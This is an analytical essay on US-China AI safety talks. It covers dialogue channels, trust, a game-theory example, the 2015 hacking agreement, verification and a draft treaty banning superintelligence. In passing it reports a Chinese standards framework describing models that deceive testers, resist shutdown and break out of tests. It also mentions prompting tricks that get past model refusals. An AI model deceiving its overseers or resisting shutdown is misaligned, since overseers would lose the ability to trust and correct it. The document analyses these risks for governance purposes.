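The effect on company practice is harder to judge. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, two months before Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. The Beijing meeting may have persuaded him, or he may have signed both because he was already worried. The Singapore contributors wrote in July 2026 that filtering training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model. Moonshot reported doing that in October, but it is not listed as a contributor and could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

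Influence seems most likely where one person takes part in both unofficial dialogues and official standard-setting. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue, helps steer the Singapore Consensus and leads TC260's working group on AI safety. TC260's latest framework describes models that deceive their testers, which was the subject of the Shanghai statement. If colleagues at the dialogue convinced Zhou of something, he was well placed to get it into a standard. Earlier drafts of the framework, with the drafters' comments, could show whether he did.

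### What the participants can't say or share

These channels also involve fewer people than they appear to. All five people from Chinese organisations on the 14-member Singapore steering committee have also taken part in IDAIS. One of the five founded Concordia AI, which also supplied a lead writer for the Consensus, runs a safety forum at WAIC and publishes the newsletter that many foreigners rely on. When several channels report the same Chinese concern, it may come from the same few people.

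Chinese experts who voice concern about AI safety don't necessarily represent the government's view. Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's outlook a minority position in Chinese AI policy, and think the government backed the association mainly to have a place in international discussions. Graylin and colleagues heard in 2026 that loss of control was still largely absent from Chinese companies' priorities. A compilation of encouraging quotations like MIRI's is useful evidence of what prominent Chinese figures say, but it can't show how much weight their views carry against economic growth.

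Participants on both sides must also consider their employers and governments. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, and American company staff can't promise anything their company hasn't approved. The Singapore contributors took part as individuals. Even people who sign the same statement can disagree about important policies. In February 2025, Fu Ying publicly challenged Bengio's warnings about open-source AI, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find.

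American and Chinese laws restrict what scientists can exchange. American export rules can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, which could plausibly include the results of a hacking test. Scientists who are unsure what is legal will probably say less than the law allows.

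Sanctions have also kept people out of ordinary scientific meetings. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, refused papers from some Chinese scholars in 2026 because of American sanctions and barred them from reviewing. Several Chinese scientific bodies then stayed away, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, and 16 societies later started their own AI governance initiative.

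Travel is another obstacle, since Chinese scientists need visas to visit the United States. IDAIS has met in Britain, Italy and China but never in the United States. Visa trouble would explain that, but so would the co-hosts' locations.

### The case for carrying on

Participants have a reasonable reply to much of this. Yao told the CnAISDA meeting in July that isolation can't make AI safe, and that open methods and tests that others can repeat would build trust. Such tests are useful even to people who distrust each other, because an American laboratory can run a Chinese test itself and check the result.

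In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports a more self-interested argument from some former American officials, that safety talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn about American weaknesses in the same way, so each side has reason both to attend and to limit what it reveals.

Scott Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues, and his co-authors argue that ideas may last longer when Chinese institutions adopt them for their own reasons than when a treaty imposes them. Their main example is the industry alliance's safety pledges. Far more Chinese companies signed these than signed the Seoul commitments, but the pledges don't include the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

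## Would either side keep a safety agreement?

Both governments would probably keep a promise that required little sacrifice or matched what they already wanted to do. Neither has given the other much reason to expect more. American sceptics and Chinese state media each accuse the other country of talking about safety to win the technology race.

### The case against trusting Beijing

Shortly before the May summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. McGuire ran AI policy towards China in Biden's White House and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

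McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist with a dangerous model. A government with those priorities would treat safety talks as a way to get American technology. His evidence is that the Chinese delegation in Geneva complained about chip controls.

He also expects Beijing to see any limit on its models as a form of arms control, which it has long refused to negotiate seriously with Washington. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders have also never had a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until that crisis, then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban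 within nine months. McGuire considers the Lima statement on nuclear weapons a special case, because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

McGuire's remedy is "maximum pressure". He wants the United States to close the loopholes in its chip controls and extend its lead over China, which he put at eight months, to 18 or 24 months. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so he thinks the controls could hurt China. In his view, Chinese leaders would then want an agreement because it would also restrain American models that frightened them, and they would keep it because they'd expect the United States to use its superior AI to detect cheating. He supports talks in the meantime, provided they cover only safety.

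R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talks but opposes signing anything, on the grounds that an agreement holds back only the side that honours it. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely, after the other signers had spent a decade planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

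Harding (2026), in the Heritage Foundation brief *Xi Comes to Washington*, judges China by whether it keeps the promises it has already made. In September he saw growing evidence that China was not keeping its May promise to buy American farm goods. But he also quoted a report that soybean purchases had picked up in the previous couple of weeks, so China may only have been late.

Events since May give McGuire's argument mixed support. Chinese negotiators came to the September talks even though export controls were off the AI agenda, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted chips. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination just after Washington had tightened its chip rules. As McGuire would expect, pressure doesn't necessarily stop the leaders from talking. However, the working-level meeting due the week after Shenzhen apparently didn't take place.

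A bigger problem is that his plan works only if Chinese leaders believe they can't catch up. Chinese models are only months behind, so the leaders have little reason to believe that yet. Tighter controls might eventually convince them, but would first strengthen the Chinese suspicion that American safety proposals are a way to hold China back.

### Talks that need little trust

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) agrees with McGuire about why Geneva failed but thinks China has changed since. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

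Singer wants the two governments to start by comparing how they test models, including how they organise red teams. Each government would keep some information to itself, such as specialised knowledge of biology and the prompting methods that testers use to make a model disclose sensitive data.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want each government to describe how it identifies and reduces a particular risk, so that the other can copy whatever it finds useful. The two sides wouldn't negotiate, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In their reading, the Lima statement already worked this way, because each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

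Good faith matters much less under this approach because neither side has made a promise it could break. An American laboratory can use a good Chinese test of hacking skill whatever the Chinese government's motives for sharing it.

McGuire and the Brookings writers MacCarthy and Schonander agree that export controls should stay out of the talks, but they disagree about the purpose of the talks. McGuire hopes that pressure will eventually produce limits on what models can do, while MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States shouldn't use safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities.

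Parallel action is limited to the precautions each side would take anyway. A government might be willing to delay a powerful model for six months of testing, but only if its rival did the same. It would then need some confidence in the rival's promise, or a way to check it.

### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures in return. Washington would be offering something valuable, since Chinese companies and officials have, according to McGuire, repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

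Many American analysts reject the idea anyway, including some who favour talks. Singer says Washington should turn it down in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any trade of better chips for limits on Chinese open-source models. Harding opposes any agreement that weakens the export controls, because the technology they restrict could strengthen China's military and intelligence services.

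The main objection to trading chips for a safety promise is that Beijing could drop the promise the day after the chips arrived, and the United States could not get the chips back. The chips would also help Chinese companies build more powerful models, which are the source of much of the danger. As McGuire points out, the United States would have to hope both that China complied and that it did not use its stronger AI against American security.

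Washington could reduce the risk by sending the chips in instalments and stopping if China broke the agreement. Chips go out of date within a few years, so the threat to stop would keep some force. But Chinese companies would then depend on a supply that Washington could cut off at any time, which Beijing has been trying to avoid.

Beijing has already shown this reluctance with the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip that Washington had approved for sale to Chinese companies. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Beijing deliberately slowed purchases while officials debated whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but security officials were suspicious of them.

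This is a problem for McGuire's argument, because a government that came to safety talks mainly to get chips would presumably buy the ones already on offer. He could reply that Beijing wants better chips, or the equipment to make its own. Even so, Beijing might well reject a chips-for-safety deal from Washington.

### What Chinese writers want from Washington

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, criticises both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks but treats China's progress in AI as a threat and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. Xiao adds that Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not published a clear agenda, so the Americans have shaped much of the agenda.

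In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao proposes that cooperation start with preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could identify critical infrastructure that needs protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities involving AI. Xiao argues that cooperation is in both countries' interest, since neither benefits if a small group can use AI to develop biological weapons.

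Xiao mainly asks that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. For Washington, this would be a much smaller concession than lifting its chip controls. If American officials wanted to find out whether Beijing would negotiate seriously, they could agree to this for a few weeks without giving up much.

The Party's own newspaper sounds less accommodating. A People's Daily commentary on 1 June called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain", but it also accused some Americans of using investment restrictions, chip controls and limits on cloud computing to turn AI into a weapon (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Trivium China, a consultancy, read the commentary as attaching conditions to safety talks (*US-China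 AI safety talk comes with conditions*, 2026). Later in June, People’s Daily Online (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers despite the presidents' agreement to talk.

McGuire could fairly cite these articles as evidence that Beijing links safety to access to technology. But the articles complain about export controls without making their removal a condition for talks, and the September round went ahead while the controls were still in force.

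### "Cold War playbook"

Chinese state media were much harsher in September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for moderating frontier AI development. China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Its editorial compared the three companies' proposed coordination to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development.

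China has some reason to suspect that an American proposal to slow down is a way to stay ahead, since American companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down equally. But an American company that slowed down alone would lose ground, so proposing a slowdown carries some risk for the Americans too. A Chinese negotiator could test the proposal by asking the Americans to commit to specific limits first.

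China Daily published its editorial on 14 September, the same day TC260 issued its framework describing models that resist shutdown and break out of tests. Chinese officials can evidently take the danger seriously and still think American companies are exploiting it. They have also slowed their own industry when they saw a reason to. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules on generative AI.

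### Why Beijing might doubt an American promise

Some of the Chinese doubts come from recent experience. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. The government later lifted its restrictions on Fable. The United States had broken no promise to China, but the episode showed how quickly it can cut off foreign access. Similarly, according to Harding, China reportedly hesitated to buy Boeing aircraft because it feared relying on support that the United States could later restrict.

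A new president can also abandon a predecessor's agreements. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, which it had agreed to three years earlier with China and other parties. A successor could drop any AI agreement that rests on Trump's personal understanding with Xi at least as easily.

American statements also give Chinese officials good reason to suspect that US safety proposals are meant to help widen the American lead in AI. Bessent has said that the United States can hold AI talks because it is ahead, and McGuire openly recommends combining talks with a campaign to extend that lead.

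China has also been outside the main American effort to defend against AI hacking. Anthropic's Project Glasswing helps about 150 organisations in 15 countries protect their systems from the kind of attacks Claude Mythos made possible. None of them is Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to Brookings. Lee says Beijing worries that American firms will build powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stay exposed. She thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication, whatever happens with chips.

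### A two-player example

Two governments with these suspicions might break an agreement that would benefit both, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each chooses between developing AI carefully and rushing. A side that leads gets 10 points, a side at parity gets 6, and a side that trails gets 2. If only one side rushes, it leads. Otherwise, they end up at parity.

Rushing can also cause a disaster, in which each side loses D points. The chance of a disaster is zero if both sides are careful, 15% if one rushes and 20% if both do. The table shows one side's average result, and the other side faces the same choice.

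| | The other side is careful | The other side rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 6 | 2 − 0.15D |
| Rush | 10 − 0.15D | 6 − 0.20D |

If the other side is careful, rushing gains 4 points but adds a 15% chance of disaster. Rushing is therefore worthwhile if D, the number of points lost in a disaster, is below about 27 (0.15D < 4). If the other side is already rushing, joining in still gains 4 points but adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile as long as D is below 80.

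| Cost of a disaster (D) | Both careful | Only this side rushes | Only the other side rushes | Both rush | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 4 | Rush, whatever the other does |
| 50 | 6 | 2.5 | −5.5 | −4 | Copy the other |
| 100 | 6 | −5 | −13 | −14 | Be careful, whatever the other does |

When D is below about 27, both sides rush and do worse than if both had been careful, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise without enforcement would not help, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its word.

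When D is between about 27 and 80, each side wants to be careful if the other is, so a promise can hold if both believe it. At D = 30, a side should be careful only if it thinks the other is at least 83% likely to be careful too. At D = 50, a 30% chance is enough. Above 80, each side is careful for its own sake and hardly needs an agreement.

So the game the two governments are playing depends on how large they think the danger is. If Washington puts D at 50 and Beijing puts it at 20, Beijing will rush. Washington's best reply is to rush too, although it would have kept an agreement with a more worried partner. The result can be the same if both put D at 50 but each believes the other puts it at 20. Both then rush, and each takes the other's rushing as proof that it was right about the other's estimate.

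McGuire's description of Beijing fits the low range, as does CAICT's ranking of losing control of general AI as a medium-to-low priority. But Chinese officials' estimate of the danger can rise. According to Lee, they first suspected that the claims about Mythos were American hype and later became concerned. Exchanging test results, as Singer suggests, could raise their estimate further if the tests reveal something alarming.

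McGuire's own strategy would change a different payoff. If China had no realistic chance of taking the lead, it could no longer win 10 points by rushing. But pressure might also make trailing look worse. If trailing were worth −10 points instead of 2, each side would rush if the other did, as long as D was below 320.

The points are invented, so only their proportions matter, not the specific values of 27 and 80. The loss from a disaster must be nearly seven times a side's gain from pulling ahead before it makes sense for either side to trust the other. The model omits several factors. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later, which makes promises easier to keep. But a government may not notice for months that its rival is rushing. Companies often make the real decisions, and their share of the gains and losses differs from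 their country's. The United States also starts ahead, and even two careful countries would face some risk of disaster.

### The 2015 promise on hacking

The closest real test is an agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015. Each side promised to give up something profitable and easy to hide. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) says neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable, though neither president said so. Burke's *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021) says the agreement was the first time a Chinese leader had recognised the American distinction between the two kinds of hacking. The G20 countries adopted almost the same wording two months later.

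The best public data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them on American organisations' networks. The monthly figure fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, which uses the same data.

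The steep part of the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the fall may not be evidence of compliance. FireEye credits several causes, including Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and was reportedly preparing sanctions just before the summit. Xi was also bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves. FireEye's chief intelligence strategist told MIT Technology Review that China could accept the agreement because it "had already changed direction".

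Lawfare published a more favourable reading, in which theft of American intellectual property quickly fell to almost nothing after the agreement. FireEye did see 13 groups break into corporate networks in the following months, but in several cases it did not see the hackers take any data. Theft may have fallen more than break-ins did, or the hackers may have been keeping their access for later.

The numbers are also open to question. FireEye could see only its own customers and sources, which a critic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor called a small sample. Hackers who got better at hiding would look as if they had stopped. Segal cites a report by the security firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016, so some hackers may have switched targets. However, the heads of the NSA and the CIA also reported fewer attacks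 from China, so the decline was probably real. Even so, an Obama administration official told Fortune (2016) that the administration was not ready to declare full compliance.

The wording of the promise also made it hard to tell whether China had kept it. One group spent months in an American technology company's network and collected files on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. Without knowing who used the files, nobody could say whether China had broken its promise. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) calls this a grey zone. Burke adds that the first Trump administration made the line between commercial and national security spying even harder to draw by treating economic security as part of national security.

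The agreement had clearly weakened by 2018, though the evidence was still mixed. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019) reports that in August 2018 an American intelligence official said Chinese cyber activity was continuing "at volumes significantly lower" than before the agreement. Four months later, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) notes that the alleged campaign had lasted 12 years. If the charges are right, some of the theft continued during the agreement's best period. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking broke China's commitment, and Geller's news report called the 2015 agreement dead.

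Analysts still disagree about whether Beijing ever meant to keep its word. The Cipher Brief reports a common suspicion that China had only changed tactics temporarily, and notes that China never admitted to the earlier hacking. Burke considers this possible, but also suggests that Xi may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama that expired when Trump took office.

China's record looks worse on a related promise, not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. Morrison lists eight occasions between 2010 and 2016 when China made this promise, and the US Trade Representative was still complaining about the practice afterwards. That office was a party to the dispute, but China probably wouldn't have had to repeat the promise so often if it had been keeping it.

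The 2015 agreement probably helped to extend a decline that American pressure and Xi's own reforms had started. McGuire can point to the indictments and the threat of sanctions, while MacCarthy and Schonander can point out that the United States asked China to do something it had already begun doing for its own reasons. An AI agreement would be harder to judge, because hackers leave traces on their victims' networks that a company like FireEye can count, while a laboratory that skips a safety test leaves no such trace for outsiders to find.

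## What could the two sides agree on, and could it be checked?

Washington and Beijing could warn each other of accidents and compare safety tests without inspecting anything. A limit on how powerful an AI either side may train would need inspectors in data centres, and a limit set at a fixed number would be out of date within a year or two. Outsiders can check some promises about how armies and companies use AI quite easily, and others hardly at all.

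### Which subjects are safe to share?

Joint work on safety can help a rival. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them safer, but also much more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four ways such work can backfire. It can make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about weapons and infrastructure, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

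In the past, rivals have found subjects that avoid these problems. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

| Subject | Could it help a rival build better AI? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a rival abuse it? |
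|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for testing models | Yes, if testers share their best prompting tricks | Yes, for tests of hacking or weapons skills | Mainly in joint tests that give access to models |
| Incident definitions and forms | Hardly | Hardly | A side may push terms that suit it |
| Research on verification | Rarely | Sometimes, about chips and data centres | Yes, through a hidden flaw that fakes compliance |
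| Interpretability | Possibly | Yes for closed models, no for open-weight ones | Hardly, if the work is public |

Testing methods can help a rival improve its product. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best possible performance out of it, and developers can use the same techniques to make their models better. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. Anyone trying to build a hacking model can also use a good test of hacking skill to measure their progress. Jointly writing ordinary test questions carries much less risk.

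A shared definition of an AI incident is safer, because officials would mostly be writing down what both sides already know. They would have to decide how serious an accident must be to count, what a report should contain and who receives it. A completed report is more sensitive than a blank form, since it may describe a software flaw that the victim hasn't fixed yet. The two sides could agree to limit the first warning to what is happening and whose systems are in danger, and to send the technical details after the flaw is fixed.

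Verification research looks safe for a different reason. A verification method confirms or refutes a claim already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, so it needn't reveal anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. To stop a partner from planting a flaw in the verification tools, the researchers suggest developing them in public and paying people who find bugs.

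They don't assess interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but their test fairly clearly favors cooperation on it. The work requires access to a model's parameters. American companies wouldn't share theirs, but researchers anywhere can already download the Chinese models Kimi or GLM and study the same model. The main worry is that understanding models better would help people build stronger ones. That risk seems modest compared with the benefit of a method that could show when a model is deceiving its testers, a problem for laboratories in both countries.

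Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and shared protocols are easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on than testing methods. The governments are starting with incident warnings, which are an easy subject, and testing methods, which are a hard one. The exchange on testing could go well if officials compare how they organise tests and keep their prompting techniques to themselves. It's odd that verification isn't known to be on the agenda, since it is one of the safest subjects and takes the longest to prepare.

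### What the documents have in common

Even when a subject is safe to discuss, talks may make no progress if only one side cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, then graded how closely the two countries agreed.

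| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users kept in the dark about how a system works | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, opaque models, failure in unusual conditions | Testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, controls on inputs |

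The two sides agree most strongly on uncontroversial goals, such as making AI reliable. On dangerous capabilities, both countries' documents mentioned chemical weapons, but the two sides were concerned with rather different things. CAICT tested whether a model would discuss hazardous chemicals, and classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss chemicals and still fail the American one if a simple trick got around the refusal.

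The weak agreement on disclosure is a bad sign for the incident channel, which depends on companies telling somebody what went wrong.

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and both countries' policies have changed since. The American half relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has rescinded. The Chinese half predates all three of TC260's safety frameworks, the latest of which describes models that resist shutdown and deceive testers. So Chinese documents are probably now closer to the American concerns of 2024, but the American government's current written position is less clear.

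Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the work. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing models. Technical standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and companies would agree on labels for AI-generated content. This makes sense because a dispute over bioweapons tests needn't delay a standard for watermarks.

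### Would a Shanghai test count in California?

Zhou Bowen, who leads TC260's working group on AI safety, has suggested that countries look into recognising each other's test results. Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a foreign laboratory's result in place of its own. Governments already do this for some goods, such as radios, so that manufacturers needn't pay to test the same product twice.

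Full recognition of AI tests is a long way off. A Chinese certificate covers political content that an American regulator has no reason to test, and Chinese regulators aren't going to drop that part. But the two sides could recognise one piece at a time. A score for hacking skill, for example, might count in both countries if three things were true:

- Both laboratories ran the same test under the same conditions, with the same number of attempts and the same tools.
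- Both knew exactly which model the score belonged to. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, which would change if anyone altered the model.
- Each had reason to think the other laboratory had reported honestly.

With closed models, the honesty of a reported score is the hardest thing to check. If OpenAI sent a score to Beijing, Chinese officials couldn't repeat the test with the safeguards off. This is hardly a problem for open-weight models, because an American laboratory can download the Chinese model and run the test itself, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. Under mutual recognition, Americans could therefore at first check Chinese scores much more easily than Chinese officials could check American ones. American companies could reduce this imbalance a little by giving Chinese testers limited access to older models.

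A less ambitious version would be useful sooner. Laboratories in the two countries could each test the same published model, compare scores and work out why they differ. For example, if Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a model could take over a browser and CAISI found that it couldn't, they could try to find out which of them had missed something.

### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What the other side would need to check | How someone could cheat |
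|---|---|---|
| Notifying each other of incidents | Very little | Keep an accident quiet |
| Sharing testing practice | Whether the methods work, by trying them | Hold back the best methods |
| Limiting dangerous uses | How weapons, command systems and hackers operate | Change the software, or never follow the rule |
| Limiting training | Where the large groups of chips are, and what they are doing | Hide chips, or train more efficiently |

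Notification needs the least checking because a false alarm gains the sender little and a true one helps both sides. In mid-November the channel still wasn't operating, and senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even a working channel might have little information to carry. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's AI companies now supply the information it would need. US federal law doesn't require AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. CAISI has about $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but splits oversight among several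 agencies. Each government therefore has work to do at home that doesn't require the other's consent.

Shared testing practice partly checks itself. If a Chinese laboratory sends over a poor test, American engineers will find out when they run it.

Outsiders can check limits on public AI models more easily than limits on military AI. If both governments promised that their companies' public models would refuse to help make nerve gas, anyone with an account could test that. Foreign researchers have already run similar tests on Chinese models. If both governments promised that a human would approve every drone strike, an inspector could take a drone apart and find the approval button, but an engineer could remove the requirement with a software update the next day. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has this weakness. The best evidence of a violation would probably come from the battlefield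 after the strike.

Limits on training need far more inspection than any of these, but large-scale training uses buildings, electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could check.

### A draft ban on superintelligence

The most demanding design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make such a system safe.

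The treaty counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are so low that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

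The draft treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was standard in AI data centres a few years ago, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries that stayed out of the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful countries could join later. A technical body would keep the list of approved methods and coordinate the inspections. Each government would also use its own spies and satellites, since neither would rely entirely on an international body. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and as a last resort could disrupt the offending project.

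The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips, so AI would keep improving if the treaty limited only chips.

The first objection they answer is that governments could wait and stop later, when the danger is clearer. They reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that stopping is harder afterwards because inspectors then have to control who runs the dangerous model as well as who trains new ones. This argument is strong, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and inspectors can't control copies of a model that somebody has published.

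Another objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it requires states to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept some of this but think that superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would concentrate power far more. How convincing their reply is depends on how soon one expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away would expect the treaty to bring decades of surveillance for very little benefit.

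Their case also depends on a high estimate of the danger. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and few people would disagree. But officials who put the chance at one in 100,000 would weigh it against the medicines and economic growth that better AI might bring. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, and adding the rest as concern grows.

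Each government would also have its own objections. The draft concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead. Beijing could object that the halt would preserve that lead, because American companies would keep their stronger existing models throughout. China also officially wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes such a system, with fair representation for all countries. A two-member council is hard to reconcile with that position, though Beijing might privately find it attractive.

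### Could America slow down alone?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the first estimate. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and argues that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work so closely. These companies train on American models' outputs, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and read their research. On this account, Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did, so the United States might regulate its own companies without a treaty and still stay ahead.

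This usefully corrects the common assumption that China would carry on at full speed, but it only addresses who leads. If the fear is that a sufficiently powerful AI would escape anyone's control, a slower Chinese company could still build one later. A unilateral American slowdown would give researchers more time to work on safety, while the treaty is meant to halt development.

### How would anyone check a limit on training?

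Chinese and Western researchers are now studying this question together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, draw on past cooperation between rivals to examine what the two countries could do jointly and where the limits are. (Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum is an author of that paper and of both studies of which subjects to discuss, so their shared enthusiasm for dialogue is not three independent opinions.)

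The two sides could agree to register AI chips and inspect data centres. Every chip would get a serial number in a register, and its owner would report each sale or move. Inspectors would then visit data centres, often at random, to count the chips. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips suit this approach because so few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between six and 59.

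None of this requires new technology, and a government could start registering new chips as soon as it passed a law. Existing chips are harder to account for because smuggled ones are undocumented, and Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding some. They propose searching for existing chips with sales records, intelligence and surprise inspections. China also makes its own AI chips, and American inspectors would have to rely on Chinese factory records for those.

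Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, either, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one.

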